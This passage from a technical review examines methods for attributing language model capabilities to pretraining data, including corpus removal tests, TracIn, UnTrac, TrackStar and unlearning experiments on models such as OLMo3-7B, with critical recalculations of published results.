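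Isonuma and Titov found that this setup overstates the influence of large corpora, so they trained every model for the same number of steps. Over 40,000 steps, training makes about 1.43 passes over the remaining text when Pile-CC is removed, and 1.05 when Wikipedia is removed. A repeated page usually teaches less than a new one, so the repetition may still add a small penalty for removing a large corpus. Filling the gap with new text avoids the repetition, but the test then measures the effect of replacing the corpus rather than removing it.

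Even with equal training time, the corpora differ in size. Removing Pile-CC changes 30% of the mixture, while removing Wikipedia changes 5%. Comparing whole corpora is right for a developer deciding whether to keep each one as it stands. Finding out which kind of text is most useful per token requires removing the same amount of each, which Isonuma and Titov did in another version with 40,000 sequences from every corpus. Summed influence scores are the natural prediction for removing whole corpora, and mean scores for removing equal amounts.

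Random variation between runs can also hide an effect or look like one. If a benchmark score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, and a researcher trains r models with the corpus and r without it, the standard error of the difference is σ × √(2/r). If σ is 1 point and there is one run of each kind, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a measured gain of 2 points could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes eight runs of each kind.

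### Books and newspapers in Norwegian models

A much larger test took place in Norway, where the government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 language models with seven billion parameters, one per configuration. The base dataset had 40 billion words and left out the books and newspapers that publishers control, while the extended dataset included them and had 82 billion words. The team trained a model from scratch on each dataset for 64,000 steps of about 4 million tokens. This is roughly 256 billion tokens, or about three passes over the base dataset and two over the extended one.

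The researchers repeated the comparison with models that started from the parameters of Mistral 7B, which was trained mostly on English. They also trained the finished base model for another 10,000 steps on one type of restricted text at a time. The table shows the base model's scores out of 100 on nine skills, and some of the changes. The Mistral column compares the two models that started from Mistral.

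| Skill | Base score | Extended dataset | Extended dataset, from Mistral | Extra steps on newspapers | Extra steps on fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | +7.6 | −1.6 | +7.0 | +4.6 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | −2.5 | +3.4 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | +1.3 | +0.3 | −2.8 | −4.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | +2.3 | −1.8 | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | +1.4 | +1.2 | −2.1 | +1.5 |
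| Norwegian language | 38.3 | +9.4 | −1.0 | +19.9 | +2.9 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | +8.6 | +0.3 | −3.2 | −4.0 |
| Translation | 41.6 | −1.4 | +1.3 | +11.3 | −4.3 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +4.7 |
| Total | 414.0 | +27.9 | +2.7 | +26.4 | −5.8 |

The extended dataset raised the total by 6.7%, with over 90% of the gain coming from sentiment analysis, Norwegian language and summarisation. But the restricted books and newspapers make up only about 27 billion of the 42 billion extra words. To keep the language proportions constant, the researchers also added about 15 billion words of web text, computer code, encyclopedia articles and other material. The 27.9-point gain therefore measures the effect of all the added text together. Because each configuration was run only once, we also can't tell which of the smaller changes are noise.

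The gain nearly disappeared in the models that started from Mistral. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that additional text may have helped less because these models had already trained on much more data, and that Mistral's undisclosed training data may have contained similar material. In either case, the value of the Norwegian corpus depends on what the model had already learned, so a single figure for "the effect of copyrighted text" would be misleading.

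The extra steps on newspapers and fiction test the effect of adding a corpus at the end of training instead of mixing it in throughout. No control model trained for another 10,000 steps on the base data, so the changes combine the effects of the new text and longer training. On both summarisation and reading comprehension, all nine models with extra steps scored lower than the base model, although the extended model scored higher. The restricted text may have helped only as part of a varied mixture, or the extended model's gains may have come from the added web text, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

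The effects of the corpora also did not combine in a simple way. Newspapers alone raised the translation score by 11.3 points and books alone lowered it by 2.9, but training on both for the same number of steps lowered it by 1.6. Fiction lowered the total score by 5.8 points and translated books by 4.4. However, the 10,000 training steps covered the fiction several times and the larger collections fewer times, so these totals do not compare the genres at equal repetition. Fiction also gave the largest gain in variation and readability, so its low total partly reflects which skills the benchmark covers.

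Later training can shrink the difference too. After the researchers trained both from-scratch models to follow instructions, using nearly 5,000 examples, the extended model's lead fell from 27.9 points to 13.0.

### Unlearning as a substitute for retraining

Each of the Norwegian models trained from scratch took about 50,000 hours of processor time. Isonuma and Titov proposed a much faster test called UnTrac, which starts from the finished model and unlearns one corpus. UnTrac reverses the usual training step, moving the parameters along the gradient to raise the loss on a document:

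new parameters = old parameters + η × ∇L(z)

A corpus's influence score is the rise in the query loss after many unlearning steps on text z from that corpus. If making the model worse at predicting news also makes it worse at a benchmark, both tasks probably depend on some of the same parameters, and training on news probably helped with the benchmark.

After a single small step, the rise in query loss is approximately the learning rate times the dot product that TracIn uses. If the step also includes the inverse Hessian, the result is the influence function. UnTrac takes many steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can account for curvature and for documents in the corpus that repeat or reinforce each other.

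UnTrac needs one unlearning run per corpus. UnTrac-Inv is faster because it needs only one run in total. It unlearns the benchmark and measures how much the loss rises on each corpus. For small changes, the two versions should agree because both depend on the same dot product between the corpus and benchmark gradients. UnTrac-Inv's results become less reliable as the number of unlearning steps grows.

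### How well TracIn and unlearning predicted the removal of a corpus

De la Rosa and colleagues did not calculate influence scores, so their results do not show whether TracIn or TRAK would have predicted the effect of the Norwegian corpora. Isonuma and Titov compared TracIn with retraining but left out TRAK, noting that it needs a separate model trained on each of tens of subsets of the training data.

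The researchers trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the 320,000 sequences, or about 330 million tokens. The eight corpora were BookCorpus, CC-Stories, CCNewsV2, Project Gutenberg, HackerNews, OpenWebText2, Pile-CC and Wikipedia. They then retrained the model for the same number of steps, leaving out one corpus at a time, and measured the change in loss on three collections of undesirable text: toxic statements about minorities (ToxiGen), sentences with gender stereotypes (WinoBias) and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA). A corpus has a positive influence if removing it makes the model worse at predicting such text.

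The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the effects of retraining. TracIn used a checkpoint from every 10,000 steps. The gradient dot product and gradient cosine used only the last checkpoint.

| Method | ToxiGen | WinoBias | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corpora of equal size* | | | |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
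| Gradient cosine | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| *Corpora of different sizes* | | | |
| TracIn | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| UnTrac | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

TracIn's average correlation was 0.29 when the corpora were the same size and 0.03 when they were not. UnTrac averaged 0.49 and 0.39, respectively. Two influence function methods also did poorly with corpora of different sizes, though one reached 0.58 on WinoBias. These results are discouraging for ranking real corpora, which are rarely equal in size.

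Part of the problem may be how Isonuma and Titov calculated the scores. They applied every method to a random sample of 10,000 sequences from each corpus, and they do not mention scaling the results up to the corpus's full size. If they did not scale them, the scores behave like means, although the retraining removed whole corpora that ranged from 5% to 30% of the data. Multiplying each TracIn score by the size of its corpus might have improved the prediction or made it worse.

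The evidence for UnTrac is also weaker than the table suggests. With eight corpora, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. To make the results more stable, Isonuma and Titov split each test set into between 4 and 13 parts and averaged the correlations, but all the parts share the same eight retrained models. They also chose UnTrac's settings by its performance on ToxiGen, so only the WinoBias and TruthfulQA columns are a fair test. With rank correlations instead of ordinary ones, UnTrac's results for corpora of different sizes fell to 0.27 on WinoBias, where the gradient dot product achieved 0.45, and to 0.14 on TruthfulQA.

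One of their further experiments suggests that the optimiser is a cause of the errors. UnTrac's correlation on ToxiGen was −0.15 when they unlearned with plain gradient ascent, about the same as the gradient dot product's, and 0.42 when they used Adam. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding about mismatched optimisers. The number of steps also mattered, since one step did poorly even with Adam.

The most needed test in this area compares influence scores directly with the effects of removing whole corpora. The comparison here covers TracIn but not TRAK, uses one small model, and measures loss on harmful text. It doesn't show how well either method would predict a corpus's effect on a capability such as arithmetic or programming.

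### Where unlearning goes wrong

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, whereas training lowers a loss towards a minimum. For example, in the earlier model with a single parameter w, training on two identical documents, A and B, took w to 0.75, and retraining without A gives a query loss of 0.125. Unlearning A from the finished model, with the same learning rate of 0.5, gives these results:

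| Steps of unlearning | w | Query loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.356 |
| 4 | −0.266 | 0.801 |

One unlearning step underestimates the effect of removing A, and two steps overestimate it. After four, the model is worse than an untrained one, whose loss is 0.5. Because B is a copy of A, each step away from A also undoes what the model learned from B, whereas when the model is retrained without A, B makes up for most of what is lost. Unlearning an encyclopedia can likewise damage knowledge that the model would have learned from newspapers anyway.

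Raising the loss on a corpus can also harm unrelated abilities, because a language model uses the same parameters for grammar, for facts and for following the format of a test. A benchmark score may then fall even if the corpus had little to do with the capability. Isonuma and Titov checked for one form of this problem by fine-tuning T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, on invented tasks. Some training tasks resembled the test task, and others only shared its answer format. UnTrac correctly assigned more influence to the related tasks than to the unrelated ones, so there was no sign that format alone determined the scores. TracIn also separated related from unrelated tasks, but it assigned too much influence to the related task with the different format.

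Researchers can limit damage to the model's other abilities by alternating unlearning with ordinary training on other data. But that training may let the model relearn the removed material from similar text. Gradient ascent may also suppress an ability without erasing what supports it, in which case a little more training could bring the ability back. The corpus's measured influence therefore depends on how much ordinary training the researcher does.

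### Unlearning 48 datasets from Llama-2

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, used this alternating method on Llama-2-7B. Their 48 datasets included books, Wikipedia, scientific papers, 15 programming languages and 17 types of algorithm. For each dataset, they raised the model's loss on a sample of 2,000 texts. Whenever its perplexity on other data rose above the original level, they trained it on other data until the perplexity recovered. They then tested the model on 31 benchmarks.

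Unlearning stopped when the model predicted the chosen text as badly as the original model predicted a scrambled version of it. This probably removes too much, because a model that had never trained on mathematics would still know English grammar, so it should predict a page of mathematics much better than a scrambled one.

To check that unlearning was precise, Zhao and colleagues used it to remove the mathematics pages of Wikipedia from a model. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 28.1 on mathematics and from 5.5 to 10.6 on physics. Some effect on physics is plausible because the subjects overlap. Perplexity also rose by 12% on history and 15% on psychology, although the paper describes both, along with law and linguistics, as unaffected. Only a comparison with a model retrained without the mathematics pages could show how much of the change in any subject is due to their influence.

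The benchmark scores show stronger signs of collateral damage. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension, and MBPP and HumanEval test the model's ability to write short Python programs.

| Unlearned dataset | ReCoRD | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| Books | 0.03 | 16.8 | 13.4 |
| Wikipedia | 0.7 | 17.6 | 15.2 |
| TeX files | 0.8 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Python | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
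| HTML | 33.1 | 0.8 | 14.6 |
| GitHub | 2.8 | 14.4 | 1.2 |

Unlearning Python destroyed performance on both programming tests, as expected. But unlearning HTML, the markup language of web pages, destroyed performance on MBPP and slightly improved it on HumanEval, while unlearning GitHub code did nearly the reverse. A real loss of programming ability should lower both scores. Books, Wikipedia and TeX files (used to typeset scientific documents) have little in common, yet unlearning any one of them reduced the ReCoRD score almost to zero. Damage to how the model formats its answers would explain these results better than a loss of knowledge.

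Zhao and colleagues identify books, GitHub and shell scripts as "high-impact" datasets because unlearning each one caused larger-than-average declines in over 70% of the capabilities they measured. They also found that unlearning economics, quantitative finance and statistics papers produced similar patterns of effects, with correlations above 0.95, and they infer that these datasets can largely replace each other. This does not follow, because unlearning two datasets can cause similar damage for the same accidental reason. To test whether the datasets are interchangeable, a researcher would have to measure their overlap by retraining, as in the earlier three-corpus example.

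Meta did not publish Llama-2's training data. Most of the datasets Zhao and colleagues used came from RedPajama, a public reconstruction of the data behind the first Llama model. For some types of algorithm, they had GPT-4 write additional examples, which Llama-2 cannot have trained on. Unlearning those examples may show which of the model's abilities are connected, but not which corpus those abilities came from. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their results with TracIn or TRAK, or retrain the model with any of the datasets left out, though they planned to test their suggestions by training a model from scratch.

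### Moving up and down the gradient

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reduce one source of error by moving the model in both directions. Their method, DABGO, starts with a passage that the model has generated. It makes one copy of the model worse at predicting the passage and another copy better, using ten steps for each. Every training text x then receives the score

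score(x) = |L(x; worse model) − L(x; better model)|

The reason for using two copies becomes clearer if they move by equal and opposite amounts, d and −d. The change in the loss on x is approximately

worse model: ∇L(x) · d + ½ × dᵀ × H × d

better model: −∇L(x) · d + ½ × dᵀ × H × d

where H is the Hessian of the loss on x. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2 × ∇L(x) · d, so the curvature terms cancel. If the model already predicts x almost as well as it can, moving in either direction raises the loss on x. A method that only unlearns would count that rise as influence, while DABGO would largely ignore it.

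Berdoz and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg literature. Their main test took one training step on the highest-scoring texts and measured how much the probability of the generated passage changed. With the top 20 texts on Wikipedia, the change was 77% for their method, 68% for keyword search (BM25) and 10% for TrackStar, a gradient method that uses random projection. On Gutenberg, the changes were 471% for their method, 104% for BM25 and 61% for TrackStar. With only the top three texts on Wikipedia, unlearning alone gave 83% and the two directions together gave 101%.

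They also tested four passages from the Gutenberg model. For each passage, they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 texts, at most 0.6% of the training set, and retrained the model from scratch. Removing the texts chosen by DABGO raised the loss on the passage more than removing those chosen by keyword search, TrackStar or Gecko, which compares the meaning of texts. This is better evidence than Zhao and colleagues offer because it measures the actual effect of removing data, but the test is very small, with only four passages and a training set of 2 million tokens.

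Berdoz and colleagues did not compare DABGO with TracIn or TRAK, and they retrained without selected texts, not without a whole corpus. Averaging DABGO's scores over a corpus could also be misleading, because the scores use an absolute value, which hides whether a text helped or hindered. If half of a corpus helped with a passage and the other half hindered it, the average could still be high, even though removing the whole corpus might change nothing.

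## Attribution maps of real pretraining corpora

Retraining a model hundreds of times, leaving out a different segment of the corpus each time, is impractical. Claims about which parts of a real pretraining corpus support which capability therefore rest mostly on influence scores, with unlearning as a check. Mapping a corpus this way requires a method that can score millions of documents against a model with billions of parameters. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed TrackStar, which combines parts of TracIn and TRAK, for work on this scale.

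### How TrackStar works

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, start from the same comparison as TracIn, between a document's gradient and the query gradient, but use only the final checkpoint. Before comparing the two gradients, TrackStar puts each through four steps:

1. Divide each entry by the square root of V, the optimiser's estimate of that parameter's typical squared gradient. This accounts for the way optimisers such as Adam rescale the steps of individual parameters.
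2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
3. Multiply it by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of products of gradient entries, much like the one TRAK uses in place of the Hessian.
4. Divide it by its own length.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. With P for the random projection, this is

G(z) = R^(−1/2) × P × [∇L(z) / √V]

TrackStar(z, q) = [G(z) · G(q)] / [|G(z)| × |G(q)|]

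The rescaling has to come before the projection, because the projection mixes the parameters. The rescaling corrects only part of the mismatch between TracIn and Adam, since TrackStar still does not account for momentum or the effect of an update on later training steps.

The matrix R is the newest part. In Chang and colleagues' tests, every question about a location contains the words "is located in the following country", so a large part of each query gradient concerns that wording. Documents with similar wording then score highly for every such question. To counter this, they mix two matrices:

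R = λ × R_eval + (1 − λ) × R_train

R_train comes from training-document gradients and R_eval from query gradients. λ is 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the corpus. A direction shared by most queries has large values in R_eval, so step 3 shrinks it.

Suppose two queries have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the first entry reflects their shared wording and the second reflects the particular fact. Document A has gradient (5, 0) and document B has (5, 1). Averaging the outer products of the query gradients gives a matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so using R_eval alone divides the first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

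| Cosine with the query | Query 1, before | Query 1, after | Query 2, before | Query 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Document B | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.956 | −0.32 |

Before the correction, both documents look highly relevant to both queries. Afterwards, B is the better match for query 1 and opposes query 2.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

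Chang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for two passes over English C4, a web corpus with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then scored every passage for each of 5,415 factual questions. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse them for new questions.

They judged each method's ten highest-scoring passages in two ways. First, they used a separate language model to check whether any of the ten states the fact. Second, they measured influence with the tail-patch score, which is the change in the probability of the correct answer after the finished model takes one more training step on a single passage.

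| Method | Questions with a passage that states the fact | Average tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text similarity (Gecko) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. In a smaller test on 19.6 million encyclopedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised it by 0.52%, while those TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90%. This fits the earlier removal test with mT5, in which the abstracts TRAK retrieved mattered more than those that stated the facts.

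The tail-patch score somewhat favours gradient methods because a gradient dot product approximates the effect of one small training step. It also measures the effect of one more exposure on a finished model, not how the model would have answered if it had never seen the passage.

In the C4 test, the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine both include the optimiser correction, and they differ only in that the cosine divides by the gradients' lengths. Without that division, long irrelevant passages ranked highest. Chang and colleagues note that it is surprising for the division to improve the tail-patch score, since a real training step uses the gradient at its full length. They conclude that dividing by length removes noise.

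TRAK did far worse at this scale than in its original tests. When Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 distracting sentences per fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but with all 19.6 million sentences as candidates, it fell to 0.001. (This measure is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first, and 0.5 if one always comes second.) Chang and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the output function that TRAK uses for its gradients and to the lack of length normalisation. Success on a small set of candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method can search a pretraining corpus.

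Many of the influential passages from C4 were related to the question but did not answer it. For facts that occur 100 to 1,000 times in the corpus, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names in it. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and the top passage was about a California professor also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed Shumye's nationality from his first name. Other results were noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

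As the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained for longer, more of the top-ranked documents stated the fact. Larger models may therefore give maps that are easier to interpret. But a corpus of encyclopedia articles that contains most of the answers to a benchmark could still receive less credit than one from which the model learns general patterns about names, places and professions.

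### Repetition and misleading word overlap

In a real corpus, it is hard to tell whether an unexpected top-ranked document is an error or a real influence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns a particular value. The documents used to teach this fact were its only source, so a good attribution method should rank them first. Yu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that appear among the N highest-scoring ones.

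Increasing the number of documents that teach each fact from 1 to 50 cut TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors, which are documents written in the same form as the test question but about irrelevant functions, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero however many documents taught the fact. Recall for TrackStar, TracIn and the other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 even without distractors. Keyword search did well throughout because the function names were distinctive.

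According to Yu and colleagues, the main cause is that only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and the usual loss gives them little weight. If the model assigns probability p to a token, the gradient of the usual loss equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p / (1 − p)].

A token that states a well-learned fact may have a probability of 0.99, so its factor is 0.01. An unpredictable filler word with a probability of 0.2 has a factor of 0.8, which is 80 times larger. In an average over a whole document, filler words like this far outweigh the tokens that state the fact.

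Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds gradient and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. With 50 documents per fact and an equal number of distractors, the plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01, the same as random guessing. Recall rose to 0.30 with token selection alone, 0.35 with the log-odds gradient alone and 1.00 with both. On an existing benchmark of real facts, the log-odds gradient also improved three methods' results in retraining tests, by a factor of up to 4.9.

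Repetition also makes the scores harder to interpret. As with overlapping corpora, a low score for each of the 50 documents could correctly estimate that document's separate effect but understate the effect of all 50 together. A segment that repeatedly covers something the model has already learned may therefore look unimportant in a map based on the final checkpoint. However, these were fine-tuning experiments with short, artificial facts, and they do not show how much repetition distorts the scores for a broad benchmark.

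### A map of OLMo3-7B

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to compare the data behind social and scientific reasoning in OLMo3-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Its training corpus, Dolma 3, is public. They removed repeated documents, which left 1.26 billion, and sorted the web pages and PDFs among these into the 576 WebOrganizer segments, such as news articles about politics.

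They then drew 10,000 documents from each segment, or every document in the 17 segments that had fewer than 10,000. The sample contained 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens. The whole project, including the sorting and the later unlearning, took about 37,000 GPU-hours on H200s or their equivalent.

Of the four benchmarks, SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about school science. The other two come from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One tests knowledge of the social sciences, and the other tests knowledge of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For each benchmark, Matlin and colleagues averaged the query gradients, scored every document against that average, and took the mean score in each segment. They then standardized these means across all 576 segments, so a score of +2 means that a segment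 is two standard deviations above the average segment for that benchmark.

Averaging these scores over topics gives a score for each format.

| Benchmark | Three highest formats | Lowest format |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Customer Support (+1.07), Documentation (+0.44), FAQ (+0.35) | News Article (−0.62) |
| ARC-Challenge | Documentation (+1.97), Academic Writing (+0.66), Truncated (+0.56) | Comment Section (−0.68) |
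| MMLU Social Sciences | Documentation (+2.40), Academic Writing (+1.10), Legal Notices (+1.08) | News Article (−1.02) |
| MMLU STEM | Documentation (+2.29), Legal Notices (+1.24), Academic Writing (+0.57) | News Article (−0.75) |

Matlin and colleagues conclude that SocialIQA draws on a different part of the corpus from the other three benchmarks, with more support from conversational text. But the scores may also reflect features other than content. The "Truncated" format, which ranked third for ARC-Challenge, consists of incomplete pages, such as those behind a paywall. Technical documentation about industry was the highest-scoring segment for both ARC-Challenge and MMLU Social Sciences, and the second highest for SocialIQA. Manuals seem unlikely to teach the social sciences better than anything else on the web, so they may score highly because formal, structured text resembles a multiple-choice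 test.

Matlin and colleagues compared whole maps by correlating the benchmarks' scores over all 576 segments. SocialIQA's correlation was 0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences, 0.22 with ARC-Challenge and 0.09 with MMLU STEM. The paper gives two ranges for the correlations among those other three benchmarks, 0.76 to 0.86 in the text and 0.53 to 0.86 in two captions. An outlier statistic in the appendix fits only the wider range. It is the mean correlation among the three minus SocialIQA's mean correlation with them, which is 0.12. The statistic is 0.52, so the mean among the three must be about 0.64, below the 0.76 minimum given in the text. SocialIQA differs most from the others under either range, but the other three are probably less alike than the text suggests.

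### How much depends on one segment

The most extreme segment combines the topic Literature with the format Customer Support. It scored +16.0 for SocialIQA, −7.3 for MMLU Social Sciences, −5.8 for MMLU STEM and −1.9 for ARC-Challenge. Matlin and colleagues describe it as short questions and answers from book clubs, averaging 245 words.

This segment has a large effect on the results because it accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's map. Its standardised score is 16, which squares to 256, and the squares of all 576 scores add up to about 576. The published figures are enough to recalculate several results without it.

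| Result | Published | Without the segment |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA's correlation with MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| SocialIQA's correlation with ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| SocialIQA's correlation with MMLU STEM | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Mean score of Customer Support for SocialIQA | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Literature's score for SocialIQA minus its score for ARC-Challenge | 0.91 | 0.17 |

The last two rows keep the original scale. SocialIQA still differs from the other benchmarks, but less sharply. Customer Support drops just below Documentation, which has a mean of 0.44, so the claim that SocialIQA has its own leading format depends on this segment. Most of the evidence that literature supports social reasoning in particular also depends on it.

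Matlin and colleagues also find that social and STEM data contrast more sharply for reasoning than for knowledge, based on the largest difference for any topic, which is 0.91 in the reasoning pair and 0.63 in the knowledge pair. But the 0.91 is for Literature, an outlier. Without Literature, the largest difference in the reasoning pair would be 0.67, for Travel, only slightly above 0.63.

Matlin and colleagues applied the same method to six question sets besides SocialIQA, covering bias, pragmatics, negotiation and other social or moral subjects. The outlier segment scored above average on all six, with a mean of +4.7. However, customer support pages about history and geography averaged −9.3 on the same six sets, and it is difficult to see why such pages would hinder social reasoning.

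Both segments are very small, and the pages within each may closely resemble one another. The gradients of varied documents point in different directions, so their scores largely cancel in the average. Near-copies have similar gradients, so even small positive or negative scores add up instead of canceling. A segment's extreme score could therefore partly reflect how uniform its pages are. Removing near-copies within each segment and recalculating the means would test this explanation.

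### The unlearning check

Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by making the base model forget selected documents and measuring the loss of accuracy. For each topic, they compared the effect of forgetting the documents that scored highest for a benchmark with that of forgetting random documents from the same topic. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the page that accompanies the project's data, lists 200 documents in the high-scoring set and 1,000 in the random set, but the paper's method section lists 2,000 for both. With 24 topics and three random seeds, there were 72 comparisons per benchmark.

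The next table shows how much more accuracy the model lost by forgetting the high-scoring documents.

| Benchmark | Median difference, in percentage points | 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 | 0.00001 |
| MMLU STEM | +0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.028 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | +0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 | 0.227 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 |

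Forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly did more damage than forgetting random ones for SocialIQA. The effect is weak for MMLU STEM, where one test found it significant but the interval includes zero, and there is no reliable effect for MMLU Social Sciences. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. Matlin and colleagues report these exceptions and describe the validation as partial. ARC-Challenge is the STEM half of the reasoning comparison, so the check supports only the other half.

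Comparing documents within a topic controls for some of unlearning's general weaknesses, such as damage to abilities unrelated to the removed text. But it shows only that, within a given topic, TrackStar can pick out documents that matter more for SocialIQA than random ones do. It doesn't test whether some topics and formats matter more than others, which is what the map is meant to show. To test that, a researcher would have to make the model forget the same number of random documents from each segment, then check whether the damage is greater for segments with higher mean scores.

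The map fails in one further experiment that comes close to this test. Matlin and colleagues made the model forget documents from one topic at a time, then measured its accuracy on ToMBench, a test of reasoning about what other people think and feel. They used three kinds of question, about hints, social blunders and stories with hidden motives. Forgetting the Social Life topic lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points more than the control did, though the interval was wide, from 11 to 38 points. Forgetting science and technology made almost no difference.

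Social Life was thus the most important topic according to unlearning, but its influence score was middling. Across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between influence and damage was about zero. Matlin and colleagues note that the model's scores on some parts of ToMBench were at their ceiling, which weakens the test. They base their conclusion about ToMBench on unlearning alone. This is still the study's most direct comparison of a topic's influence score with the effect of unlearning it.

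The August 2026 revision of the paper reports replications on two other open models, Comma v0.1 (trained on openly licensed text) and DCLM-Baseline-7B (trained on filtered web pages), each scored against its own corpus. According to the revision, unlearning was again selective on both models, but the maps were specific to each model and corpus. The selective unlearning strengthens the case that TrackStar finds relevant documents. However, the differences between the maps weaken any general claim about which kind of text supports social reasoning, and a developer with a different corpus would need to make a new map.

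### Average influence and total contribution

Matlin and colleagues sampled the same number of documents from every segment, so their results describe the average document in each. They chose this design because a proportional sample of the same size would have left 426 segments with fewer than 10,000 documents, and many with too few for a stable estimate. As a result, the map does not show which segments contributed most in total.

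The outlier, Literature and Customer Support, has about 34,000 documents and 10 million tokens in the full corpus. Academic writing about science and technology has 44 million documents and 305 billion tokens, over 14% of the corpus. Even if the average academic document had only a thousandth of the influence of the average document in the outlier, the academic segment would contribute more in total. But multiplying each segment's mean influence by its number of documents wouldn't give a reliable total, because TrackStar divides every gradient by its norm.

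The sample also counts each document once, whereas training repeated documents the developers considered good. The full training mixture contains about 3.9 billion documents, of which 1.26 billion are distinct, so each distinct document appeared about three times on average. A segment of highly rated pages may therefore have had more effect in training than the map suggests.

The 576 segments cover web pages and PDFs, which make up 87% of the distinct documents. They leave out Stack-Edu (program code), FineMath (mathematical web pages), arXiv papers and Wikipedia. This is a serious gap when comparing social and STEM reasoning, because the omitted text is mostly technical. The map can show which web pages and PDFs score highly for ARC-Challenge, but not whether code or mathematics would have scored higher.

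*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Ruis and colleagues, concluded that when models reason, they draw much more on documents that demonstrate a method, such as worked solutions and computer programs, than on documents that contain the answer. Chang and colleagues point out that the study searched only a small part of the pretraining corpus and covered fewer than 100 model predictions, so its conclusion is tentative. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Ruis and colleagues looked at what individual documents teach, and a WebOrganizer format such as Documentation can contain both lists of facts and instructions for solving a problem.

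Like Ruis and colleagues, Matlin and colleagues also used two versions of the model. They calculated document gradients on the base model, which had only been pretrained, and query gradients on an instruction-tuned version, because it answers benchmark questions more reliably. A dot product of gradients from two sets of parameters is a rougher approximation than one from a single set, and it assumes that instruction tuning did not change which parameters matter for the benchmark. The unlearning check used the base model, so a disagreement between the scores and the damage from unlearning might partly reflect the difference between the two versions.

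Standardising also removes information. A segment that scores −1 is below average, but its documents may still help with the benchmark. The scores were roughly centred on zero before standardising, so the large ones probably have the right sign. But their sizes cannot be compared between benchmarks, because +2 for SocialIQA and +2 for MMLU STEM could correspond to very different effects on accuracy.

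### Whether another method would draw the same map

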